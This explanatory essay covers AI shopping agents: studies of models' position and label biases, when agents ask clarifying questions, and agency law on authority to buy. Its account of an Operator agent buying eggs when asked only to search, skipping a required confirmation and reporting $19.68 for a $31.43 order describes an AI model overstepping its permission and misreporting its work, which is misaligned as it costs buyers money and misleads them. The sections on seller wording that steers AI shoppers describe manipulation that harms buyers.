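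Counting rejections is also seriously flawed because it treats them all alike. If 2% of buyers would reject one snack because they are allergic to nuts and 10% would reject another because it is dull, an agent following this rule would choose the snack with nuts. The rule also ignores how much the other buyers would like each option. A sensible compromise is to treat constraints and soft preferences differently. The agent first discards options that a sizeable share of buyers would refuse, or that would do a few of them real harm, and then chooses the remaining option that buyers would like most on average.

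### The model's choice when nobody specifies one

An agent could do all of this arithmetic, but many agents instead pass the list of offers to a language model and buy what it picks, so the model's tendencies fill the gap.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured these habits in a mock online shop. The page showed two rows of four products, all from one of eight categories, such as staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. The researchers told the model that the buyer had given no particular requirements and asked it to judge what would suit "a typical person". They treat the resulting choices as the model's prior, the rule it follows when it has no information about the buyer.

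The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category. Each version shuffled the products, changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. They then fitted a logit model to the software's choices, as economists do with the choices of air travellers, and used it to put a monetary value on attributes including a product's position on the page.

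| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured columns | second and third | first | third and fourth |
| Price rise that a move to the top row would offset | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| Chance of selection, from 10%, after a 0.1-star higher rating | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Chance of selection, from 10%, with an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chance of selection, from 10%, with a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

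All three models chose cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products more often, as a sensible shopper would. Their sensitivity to price was close to published estimates for human shoppers. The effect of a product's position on the page is much harder to defend. Claude Sonnet 4 was as likely to choose a product in the top row as the same product in the bottom row at half the price.

The models also differed in what they chose for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, while the other two models chose it in about 25%. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the most popular lamp and the most popular toilet paper both changed, and a slight bias against the top row became a bias towards it. A buyer whose agent ran on that model would have started getting different products without changing anything.

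Allouah and colleagues also worry that some brands never sold at all, but this is less clearly a fault. If 60% of buyers prefer brand X and 40% prefer brand Y, an agent that knows nothing about the buyer is right 60% of the time if it always buys X, but only 52% of the time if it picks X and Y in those proportions. The concentration may well harm competition, but a single buyer gains nothing from an agent that varies its guesses.

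### Instructions to ignore position or save money

Allouah and colleagues then added a sentence telling the models not to be influenced by position and, in another version, also said that the user was price sensitive. The table shows how much being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of selection, where 1 would mean no effect.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
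| Default | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Ignore position | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Ignore position, user is price sensitive | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Asking the models to ignore position left most of its effect in place. The effect also persisted when the models received a plain text list of products, so it doesn't come from how they read screenshots.

The remark about price had a far larger effect. Under the default prompt, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of selection by around 20%. With the remark, it raised them by 81% for Claude Sonnet 4, 101% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 165% for GPT-4.1. Ratings counted for much less, and the "Overall Pick" label stopped mattering for two of the three models.

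One short phrase moved the models a long way towards optimising a single stated criterion. That helps a buyer who cares mainly about price, but it is somewhat worrying for one who types "cheap" and means a normal flight at a low fare. None of the products was the equivalent of a fourteen-hour flight, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would have bought one.

### Choices between two products

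Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models. In each trial, an agent had two product pages open, for products in the same category with fairly similar prices and ratings, and had to add one product to the cart. Thirty people made the same kind of choice for comparison.

In 14 of the 17 models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 34 to 81 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people. A lower price raised it by 15 to 34 points in 13 models, compared with 9 points for people. When the two ratings were equal, the models chose mainly on price, and Llama 4 Maverick became 93 points more likely to choose the cheaper product. The size of the difference mattered little, and a small one was often enough to settle the choice. In a separate test, pricing one product at twice the other had only a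 modest effect, and a rating one point higher rarely had a significant effect.

For ratings and prices, Cherep and colleagues go too far in describing this as a stronger bias than people have. The human effects were too small to distinguish statistically from zero, and people shopping for themselves have tastes that an agent buying for a stranger can't see. If two kettles differ only in their reviews, always choosing the better-reviewed one is a good policy, but it becomes a bad one when the agent acts on a gap of a tenth of a star and ignores something the buyer would have cared about.

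The order effects can't be justified in the same way. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 points more likely to choose the product it viewed first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely to. When the ratings were equal, most of the models tended to choose the second product.

Cherep and colleagues also gave six of the models a one-line description of the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget." Whatever the line mentioned dominated the models' choices, and most other considerations no longer mattered.

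### Telling a habit from an inference

Suppose an agent buys flight B for a new buyer and explains that most travellers prefer nonstop flights. That may be the reason, or the agent may have chosen B because it was at the top of the list. We can't tell from the explanation alone, but we can test it by shuffling the list. If the agent chose B based on what buyers want, it should still choose B after the shuffle, because the order of the list carries no information about buyers or flights.

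Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) point out in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that shuffling the order of products can hide a preference for whichever comes first. They showed models two matched products and put each one first in half the trials. An agent that always takes the first product will then choose each of them 50% of the time, as an indifferent agent would, so the tester has to record the position of the chosen product as well as which product it was. GPT-4o, the model they studied most closely, chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else separated the two. Llama-3.1-8B did so in about 97%, so they left it out of their comparisons between models.

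Shops often put popular products at the top of the page, and the models had no evidence that the page had been shuffled, which may explain part of their preference for the top row. It doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 favoured the left of the page and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right, since the same layout can't be evidence for both. Nor does it explain why the effect largely persisted when the models were told to ignore position.

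A second test is to word the same fact differently. Buecheler and colleagues labelled one product "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other "1 out of 10 buyers returns it." Both labels give the same return rate, yet GPT-4o kept choosing the first product until it cost 22% more than the second. Other rewordings, such as "25%" against "1 in 4", had no effect.

The opposite test is to change the buyer and keep the offers fixed. An agent that infers what the buyer wants should choose differently for a student with $150 than for a consultant with a noon meeting, and by about as much as the difference between them warrants. The switch-like responses that Cherep and colleagues saw did change with the buyer, but not in proportion to the difference.

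For flights, a developer can avoid much of the problem by having ordinary code compute the total cost of each option, as in the table above, because an option's position in the list doesn't affect the result. No such formula exists for coffee, but the agent can at least run the choice several times with the options in different orders. If the winner keeps changing, the model has no real basis for its pick, and the agent should not present it to the buyer as a considered recommendation.

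### How sellers can use the habits

Sellers can run the same tests and have a reason to. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's title in each category to appeal to a shopping agent, without inventing features. For a leather desk pad, it added "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" towards the front. The pad's share of purchases by a GPT-4.1 shopper rose by 21.8 percentage points. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but a seller can try many titles and keep the one that works.

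Buecheler and colleagues measured the value of such wording by adding a sentence to one of two matched products and raising that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o and headphones, "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8%, and "Only a few left in stock" 1.6%. The first position was worth at most 3.2% with price-sensitive models and 14.0% with GPT-4o mini. The shop, not the seller, decides which product gets that position.

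The models differ so much that a seller can't rely on the same trick working with all of them. The best-seller sentence that was worth 12.9% with GPT-4o was worth only 1.8% with Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o is also old now, and newer models may respond more or less strongly.

It is sometimes rational for an agent to respond to these sentences. "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" is evidence of what buyers in general want, which is what an agent needs when it knows nothing about its own buyer. But the seller wrote it. An independent count of sales would deserve some or all of the weight that GPT-4o gave the claim, while an agent that can't check the claim should discount it heavily. If it doesn't, the buyer is unlikely to notice, because they receive a decent pair of headphones and may never see the identical pair listed further down the page for $17 less.

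## Deciding whether to ask, and what to ask

After considering the wording, the past orders and what most buyers want, an agent has a best guess and a rough idea of how likely that guess is to be wrong. It can act on the guess or ask the buyer first. Asking can help because the buyer often knows things the agent can't infer, such as a meeting that isn't in the calendar, but an agent that asks about every gap hands most of the work back to the buyer.

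The usual rule is to ask when the *value of information*, meaning how much the answer would improve the agent's choice on average, outweighs the burden of interrupting the buyer. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, applied this kind of reasoning in a 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His program read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, went ahead with the scheduling if it was high, and asked the user if it was in between.

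### What a question is worth

If one question would settle the matter, its value is

value = P(guess is wrong) × cost of a wrong guess × P(buyer can answer)

Suppose a wrong guess costs the buyer $60.

| Chance that the guess is wrong | Value if the buyer can always answer | Value if the buyer can answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $12.00 | $6.00 |
| 2% | $1.20 | $0.60 |

Suppose also that the buyer needs one minute to answer and four more to get back to what they were doing. At $35 an hour, roughly what leisure travellers will pay to shorten a flight by an hour, those five minutes cost $2.92. The agent should ask in both cases in the first row and in neither case in the second row.

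A question also delays the agent while it waits for a reply, and asking too much can lose the buyer's trust. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) count both against asking in *LHAW*, a study of agents that have to complete long tasks with missing details. If the buyer takes three hours to reply, and there is a 10% chance that the fare rises by $40 in that time, waiting adds $4 on average to the cost of asking. Pu and colleagues endorse the same rule as Horvitz but leave putting a dollar value on these effects to future work, so for now an agent has to estimate it.

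A question is worthless if no answer would change the purchase. The buyer from earlier values an hour of travel at either $3 or $20. Buying the $189 nonstop (B) wastes $25.50 if the value is $3, while buying the fourteen-hour flight (A) wastes $170 if it is $20. The table shows how much it is worth to find out which value is right.

| Probability of the $3 buyer | Best purchase without asking | Value of asking |
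|---|---|---|
| 10% | B | $2.55 |
| 50% | B | $12.75 |
| 87% | A and B about equal | $22 |
| 95% | A | $8.50 |
| 99% | A | $1.70 |

Asking is most valuable when the probability is 87%, where the agent has no reason to prefer either flight, rather than at 50%, where it knows least about the buyer. If asking costs $2.92, the agent should ask when the probability is between about 11% and 98%, and otherwise buy without asking. Horvitz's program had two thresholds for the same reason.

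The value of a question also depends on what is for sale. If the airline cut the fare for B to $125, B would be both cheaper and faster than A, and the agent would have no reason to ask how the buyer weighs time against money. The agent can only learn what is for sale by searching, so it should usually search first and ask afterwards, except about details it needs for the search, such as the destination.

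### Ranking the questions about the flight

An agent with several gaps to fill can estimate the value of each question and ask the most valuable one first. Suppose it intends to buy B this Friday. The probabilities and most of the costs below are invented.

| Question | Chance that the default is wrong | Cost if it is wrong | Chance that the buyer can answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have to be in Boston by a certain time? | 10% | $150 | 100% | $15.00 |
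| This Friday or next Friday? | 5% | $189 | 100% | $9.45 |
| Are you likely to cancel? | 5% | $107 | 50% | $2.68 |
| Would you travel for 14 hours to save $60? | 10% | $25.50 | 100% | $2.55 |
| Are you leaving from Chicago? | 1% | $189 | 100% | $1.89 |
| Window or aisle? | 50% | $1 | 100% | $0.50 |

The $107 is the average amount a buyer with an 80% chance of cancelling would save by choosing the refundable flight (D), and the $189 is the price of a useless ticket.

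At $2.92 a question, only the first two are worth asking. A question is justified only when the agent is unsure of the answer and a wrong guess would matter. The agent is least sure about the seat, but a wrong seat hardly matters. A wrong departure city would waste the whole ticket, but the agent is almost certain that the buyer is leaving from Chicago.

The ranking can change after each answer. If the buyer has a meeting at noon on Friday, a fourteen-hour journey that day would get them there too late, so the fourth question becomes pointless. The question about cancelling becomes more valuable, since people reschedule meetings. This is a reason to ask one question at a time, although each message interrupts the buyer.

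In earlier work, Qian, He and colleagues (2024) also trained a small language model to ask about one detail at a time and suggest possible answers. Their paper, *Tell Me More!*, graded missing details on three levels of importance. In a request for "the best yoga class in my city", the city was at the highest level and the meaning of "best" was one level below. The vague requests in their test lacked 3.7 details on average, so an agent that asked about every gap would interrupt the buyer three or four times per request.

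An answer can also help with later purchases. In the coffee example, the agent might buy brand Y because brand X has doubled in price to $24. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the buyer would rather pay for X, in which case getting Y would be as bad for them as losing $5. Asking is then worth only $1 for this order. But if the price stays at $24 and the buyer orders monthly, the agent can use the answer twelve times a year, which makes it worth up to $12. Coffee is also less urgent than a flight, so the agent can ask a week before the bag runs out and let the buyer reply when convenient.

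### Which missing details make a difference

Pu and colleagues developed an experimental way to find out which gaps matter. They took tasks that agents could make good progress on with full instructions, removed one or two details, and ran agents several times on each shortened version. They called a gap *outcome-critical* if every run failed, *divergent* if some runs succeeded but the results varied, and *benign* if the agents reliably filled it in and succeeded.

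A purchase should count as successful if the buyer would accept the result. If a buyer says "Book us a flight" without naming their companion, the missing name is an outcome-critical gap, and the agent has to ask for it unless it can look it up. The missing departure city is a benign gap if every run picks Chicago. The coffee order probably has a divergent gap, with some runs buying X at $24 and others switching to Y. Whether the agent should ask about a divergent gap depends on how much the buyer would lose from the worse purchase.

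An agent that already repeats its choice to check for order effects could run part of this test by asking the buyer when the results differ. But it would miss cases where every run makes the same mistake. Pu and colleagues give the example of shortening "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" to "Find me all users". The short version is a complete instruction, so agents can follow it perfectly and still get the wrong result every time. Pu and colleagues discard such cases as *new tasks*. A buyer who leaves out "nonstop" has also given a complete instruction, and an agent that buys A every time would see no reason to ask.

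To choose which details to remove, the researchers had a language model score how critical each one was and how easily an agent could guess it, using 0, 0.5 or 1 for both. They then calculated

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

This is a coarse version of the flight calculation. It uses criticality instead of the cost of a mistake, and 1 − guessability instead of the chance of making one. The departure city scores 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The formula has no term for whether the person knows the answer, but this did not matter in the study because a language model played the user and had the full instructions.

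### How much agents gain by asking

In the study, agents could then ask this simulated user questions. The table shows the results for 100 shortened tasks that involved a range of online tools. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded. This is a generous standard, since a buyer usually can't book three flights and keep only the best one.

| Model | Full instructions | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed | Runs in which it asked |
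|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking recovered much of the loss, but not all. GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions per run as Claude Opus 4.5 but gained almost the same amount. A language model that judged the questions often flagged them as badly worded, most commonly because they combined several questions.

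In another experiment, Pu and colleagues changed the information Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about the user's availability and measured the gain in partial progress over 300 runs.

| What the model was told about the user | Questions asked | Gain from asking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
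| Sitting and waiting for questions | 266 | 25.6 |

The model sensibly asked fewer questions when the user was busy. The gains from asking more also shrank quickly. The first 62 questions beyond the busy user's 124 came with a further 6.6 points, and the next 80 with only 2.3. A shopping agent could likewise ask more freely while the buyer is in the app than when it has to send a notification to someone at work.

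### Why agents often fail to ask

Pu and colleagues gave their agents a dedicated tool for asking questions, which may have reminded them that they could ask. Huang and colleagues looked for questions that agents asked on their own initiative across 20,160 runs of AM-Bench, an October 2026 test of office and command-line tasks.

| What the instruction lacked | Runs with a question, detail ambiguous | Runs with a question, detail missing |
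|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Agents asked least about missing constraints, which cut compliance by an average of 73.0 percentage points but completion by only 2.1. This is probably because agents ask when they are stuck. They can't continue without a goal, but a missing constraint makes the task easier to finish, as it does for the agent that buys the fourteen-hour flight.

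Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average under full instructions. When goals were missing, the share of runs that both completed the task and complied rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When constraints were missing, it rose only from zero to 3.2%. The few agents that asked would have succeeded about 65% of the time with full instructions, so the main problem was that so few asked.

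The wording of the tasks may also have lowered compliance. In one scheduling task, the version without constraints dropped a ban on opening protected files and told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which comes close to inviting it to open those files.

The harness, the software around the model, also affected how often agents asked. Agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions when using one of the four harnesses, and in 8.5% to 10.7% when using the other three. A developer may therefore be able to make an agent ask more often without changing its model.

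In another study from October 2026, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues tested whether deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, notice missing details. They removed details from research questions and sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of having noticed. These are the results for one set of questions with all the key details removed.

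| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

No agent asked more than 18.1% of the time in any part of the study. When the researchers removed only the user's preferences, such as which criteria to compare products on, none asked more than 2.1% of the time. Those omissions also did the least harm to the reports, but a purchase depends more on preferences than a research report does.

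One question was about using a drug to control bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the question didn't mention surgery, an agent wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the study, the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so a reader would have had little warning that a report answered the wrong question. Likewise, a buyer can have little warning that a purchase is wrong when it comes with a good explanation.

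In three of the four conditions, reports in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than those in which it didn't notice the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is serious, which would explain the difference even if stating the assumption does no harm. For a purchase, a stated assumption such as "I assumed you meant this Friday" is most useful if the buyer sees it before the agent pays, and much less useful in the confirmation email for a nonrefundable ticket.

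### Questions the buyer can't answer

Asking achieves little if the buyer has no answer. Someone buying their first hiking boots may know their size and budget but have never heard of lug depth. This is the depth of the tread, and it affects the ground they can safely walk on. *Beyond expert users* divides product features into three types by what a buyer needs before they can form a preference.

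- Buyers can state a preference for a *search feature* as soon as someone asks. Price and size are usually of this type.
- For an *experience feature*, they need to see examples. A buyer may not be able to describe the neckline they want on a sweater but recognise it in a picture.
- For a *credence feature*, they need an explanation. Few people can choose between viscose and lyocell without learning what the two fabrics are like.

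Information economics distinguishes search, experience and credence features. For the Boston flight, price is a search feature. Whether two connections are tolerable may be an experience feature for someone who rarely flies and needs to see the itinerary to judge them. The risk of a cheap itinerary made up of two separate tickets is a credence feature, because the buyer has to know that the second airline may not help if the first flight is late.

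The researchers tested this idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each person saw questions about ten features and could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation. Gender was the only feature that was of the same type for everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of features that need explaining.

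These percentages may be too high because any written answer counted as a preference, and some participants may have written something just to finish. The study also had no comparison group that saw the same question twice without any help.

The second part of *Beyond expert users* used simulated buyers in a test called CoShop. Each buyer's target was a particular film, book or item of clothing, but the buyer began with only a few of their preferences. An agent could talk with the buyer for up to five turns before recommending five items, and the buyer chose one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but when it had to work through conversation, the buyer ended up with the target only 27.6% of the time.

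Much of the difficulty comes from buyers who can't answer the agent's questions. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when a question was enough to reveal any preference, but 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. All five models had a summary of the three types of feature in their instructions, and all five asked questions and showed products, but in a typical conversation none explained a technical feature. About 20% of GPT-5.2's questions asked buyers to confirm something they had already said.

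The size of these drops depends partly on the study's design. The researchers built simulated buyers who could never answer a plain question about a credence feature, and they counted a purchase as a success only if it was the one target item in a catalogue of more than 26,000 products, while a real buyer might be happy with several. The results are therefore better evidence of what the models failed to do than of how often real shoppers would end up with the wrong product.

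### Showing and explaining

Showing examples can be worth the extra time. Suppose again that a wrong guess costs $60, the agent is wrong 20% of the time, and half of all buyers can answer a plain question. Asking is worth $6.00 and costs $2.92, for a net gain of about $3.10. If the agent also shows examples to the buyers who can't answer, which takes three more minutes, and 85% of them then state a preference, the agent learns what it needs in 92.5% of cases and the net gain rises to about $7.30. If the agent is wrong only 2% of the time, neither approach is worth the interruption.

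Examples help only if the agent describes them well. The models in CoShop often repeated features that the buyer had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with ones that covered every feature in the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Real people probably wouldn't read descriptions that long. An agent could instead show two or three products that differ in the features most likely to change the choice, and point out those differences.

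A flight search gives the agent options to show the buyer. If the agent offers one flight at $189 that takes 2.5 hours and another at $129 that takes 14 hours, buyers can see a trade-off that many of them would not have thought of. The agent also learns more from their choice than from asking "How many connections would you accept?", because buyers may answer that question without knowing how long each connection takes or how much it saves.

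### How human travel agents find out

Human travel agents had to deal with vague requests long before AI agents did. In *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine travel agents and eight travellers about how they plan trips. The travel agents sent clients forms to fill in, but clients often left them incomplete or ignored them. One agent kept sending them mainly to show clients what to expect in the later conversation.

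Several of the human agents' methods made it easier for clients to answer questions. One agent always asked about a memorable experience on a past trip, which most people can describe even if they know nothing about the new destination. When clients described a special meal in Paris, she concluded that food mattered to them. When a client expressed a general interest in hiking, another agent asked whether they meant easy paved walks or dirt trails through the mountains. The agents also showed clients itineraries from earlier trips to give them something concrete to react to, and offered a few options instead of a long list.

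The travellers' accounts suggest why these methods help. One had a sense of the kind of hotel she liked but couldn't put it into words or search filters, so she preferred to browse. Another was looking for "kid-friendly" restaurants for her child and rejected one after reading a review that called it the noisiest the reviewer had ever been to. She realised from the review that "kid-friendly" included "quiet".

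The human agents also told clients when a request would not work. One regularly had to explain that four days was too short for a trip to the Maldives because the flights take so long. Asking which island the client preferred would not address that problem. Another agent advised settling the bookings that might sell out or rise in price before the rest of the trip, which fits the earlier calculation about the risk of waiting for a reply.

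Sun and colleagues recruited human agents who had good online reviews, but didn't measure whether these methods led to better trips. Seven of the nine agents specialised in leisure travel, where a long conversation takes little effort relative to the price of the holiday. The travellers also tried two AI planning tools, Gemini and Tripadvisor, and complained that these produced generic itineraries too quickly. Those sessions took place in summer 2024, so they are poor evidence of how current agents behave.

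A $189 flight doesn't justify a half-hour conversation, but an AI agent can use the same methods in a single message. If it has the buyer's records, it could write, "Last time you took the morning nonstop to Boston. There's one this Friday, October 9, for $189, or a fourteen-hour trip with two connections for $129. Which would you like?" The buyer can answer in a word, and seeing the date lets them correct the agent if they meant the following week. Including the cheaper flight also protects a buyer like the student with $150.

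## Deciding whether the agent may buy, and how much it may spend

In February 2025, the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent with its own web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" (*I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life*, The Washington Post, 2025). Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, where his credit cards were saved. It found eggs for $5.99 at Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer and, a few minutes later, got an alert that he had just bought a dozen eggs for $31.43.

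Operator placed an order when Fowler had asked for a search, so it had no permission to spend anything. It also paid far more than someone looking for cheap eggs would be likely to accept. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, service, a bag, a tip and a priority fee added $18.24. Four dozen eggs from Mercato would have cost $23.96 and met the minimum order, so unless the fees there came to $7.47 or more, Fowler could have bought 48 eggs for less than he paid for 12.

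A spending limit of $20 would have prevented this purchase, but not an equally unwanted one for $19. Asking Fowler to confirm the order could have prevented either purchase, if the request showed the right price. Operator reported the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees. If it had asked Fowler to approve a $19.68 order, he might have agreed and still paid $31.43.

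OpenAI already required Operator to ask before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had begun introducing stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. "Occasionally" suggests that this wasn't the only missed confirmation, and a buyer can't rely on a spending rule that the model follows only most of the time.

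### What the law allows a human agent to do

The main US legal test for what a person may do on someone else's behalf is in section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law that judges often consult (reprinted by Open Casebook, a collection of free legal textbooks). An agent has *actual authority* to do what the *principal* (the person giving the instruction, here the buyer) asks for or implies through words or conduct, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words, conduct and objectives when deciding how to act.

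Actual authority can be express or implied. "Order more coffee" gives a human agent express authority to buy coffee and implied authority to pay a normal delivery charge. Implied authority can also cover accepting a seller's terms. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which homeowners' roofers opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. The court held that the terms applied to the homeowners, although only the roofers had seen them. By similar reasoning, someone who books a flight for a buyer can usually accept the airline's standard terms.

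In another Open Casebook example, an administrative assistant buys the boss a $5 coffee because of a magazine article and has the seller bill the boss. The assistant probably had no actual authority, because the idea came from the magazine and not from anything the boss had said or done. By the same reasoning, an agent can use information about buyers in general to interpret an instruction to buy something, but not as a substitute for the instruction.

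KTVZ, a local news station, reported an example about quantity from US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett. A grocer who usually keeps 200 apples tells a clerk to go to the orchard and buy more. In Barrett's view, the clerk has no actual authority to buy 1,000, because a grocer who wanted such an unusual purchase would have said so more directly.

Flight D, the $412 refundable nonstop, fails this test if the buyer asked for "a cheap flight to Boston on Friday". Flight B takes the same time and costs $189, so a reasonable human agent would not think that "cheap" covered a ticket at more than twice the price. But if the buyer had called similar refundable tickets cheap before, the agent could rely on that meaning. If D were the only seat left, the agent would have to ask the buyer, because a shortage of seats doesn't make $412 cheap.

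The $24 bag of coffee is a closer case. The instruction includes no price, and "more" suggests brand X. But the buyer has never paid more than $13 for a bag, and a human assistant who noticed that the price had doubled would probably mention it before ordering. The grocer's clerk bought five times the usual stock, whereas this assistant would overspend by about $12 on the usual amount. The Restatement gives no percentage at which a purchase becomes out of the ordinary, so reasonable people could disagree.

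Even if an agent exceeds its actual authority, the buyer may owe the seller the money. Under *apparent authority*, a principal (here, the buyer) must honour the deal if the principal's own conduct gave the seller good reason to believe the agent had permission. The principal can then try to recover the loss from the agent. A shop that receives an order from the buyer's account, paid with the buyer's card, has a fairly strong argument that the order looked genuine.

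### How far this law covers software

An AI agent is not a legal agent in this sense. The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, and a buyer can't recover $31.43 from a program. Courts may still apply the reasonable-agent test to disputes about software, but the laws written for automated contracts mostly deal with whether the buyer and the shop have a contract.

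An agent's purchases usually bind the person using it. An Ohio statute, published by the legal research site Trellis, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template from the UN's trade law commission that countries can choose to enact, is more explicit about who is responsible. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person can't disown it solely because the outcome was unexpected.

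Fowler could therefore not disown the egg purchase merely because Operator had surprised him. His better argument would be that he wasn't using Operator to buy anything. A buyer who had asked for a cheap flight and received the fourteen-hour one could not argue that. Attribution does not settle every dispute, because Article 7 leaves its legal consequences to other rules and Article 8 deals separately with unexpected actions.

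Consumers may get more specific protection in Europe. The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announces model rules for consumer contracts made with "digital assistants", the institute's term for AI-driven applications that people use in transactions. Its members adopted the rules in April 2025, but they bind nobody until a legislature enacts them or a company writes them into its contracts.

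Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), one of the four people who led that project, also lists twelve broader principles for automated decision-making. They include attributing each decision to someone, making it traceable, having a human review significant decisions, and allocating the risks to the "operator". For a shopping agent, the operator could be the company that runs it, which would then pay for the eggs, or the person using it, in which case Fowler would pay.

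Companies may settle this in their terms of service before legislatures do. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes a project with UNCITRAL to write standard terms by March 2027. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft for contracts between businesses, and the institute has not yet approved it. For now, a limit that stops a bad payment protects a buyer better than a legal claim afterwards.

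### The babysitter experiments

Barrett gave the apple example in *Biden v. Nebraska*, a 2023 case about student loan forgiveness, to argue that people understand broad grants of authority in context. She also described a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card for the weekend and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter drives the children to an amusement park for two days of rides and a night in a hotel. Barrett thought it was common sense that the parent had not authorised this.

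In *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024) tested whether ordinary Americans agree. They recruited 500 people online and analysed answers from the 475 who passed attention checks. Each participant read one of five versions of the story, all ending with the children having fun. Participants judged whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction and rated how reasonable the response was from 1 to 7. Tobia and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 445 people, 38% of whom had children.

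| What the babysitter did | Reasonableness, first sample | Said it violated the instruction, first sample | Second sample | Parents in second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film for everyone | 6.84 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Played cards and didn't use the card | 5.83 | 49% | 30% | 26% |
| Took the children to an amusement park and a hotel | 4.68 | 8% | 8% | 7% |
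| Rented a film that only the babysitter watched | 3.32 | 89% | 81% | 79% |
| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator | 3.12 | 10% | 21% | 18% |

Most people thought the amusement park trip followed the instruction. Nearly as many said the same of the alligator, even though they rated it less reasonable than the babysitter's private film. People seem to judge separately whether an action is permitted and whether it is sensible. They were much stricter about spending the parent's money for the babysitter's own benefit. A shopping agent would be doing something similar if it favoured a product because the agent's developer earned a commission.

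The answers also depended on which question was asked. In the second sample, 85% agreed that the instruction authorised the amusement park trip, but only 57% thought an ordinary person would understand it to allow the trip. The second question is closer to the test in section 2.02, which depends on a reasonable understanding of the instruction. By that measure, the trip was near the limit of the babysitter's authority.

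Supporters of Barrett's view did not find the experiments decisive. One contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy concedes that the results are unfavourable to her view but calls the test far from conclusive. Another, Josh Blackman, argues that a road trip with a hotel stay would need a parent's express permission. However, the parents in the second sample answered almost exactly like everyone else.

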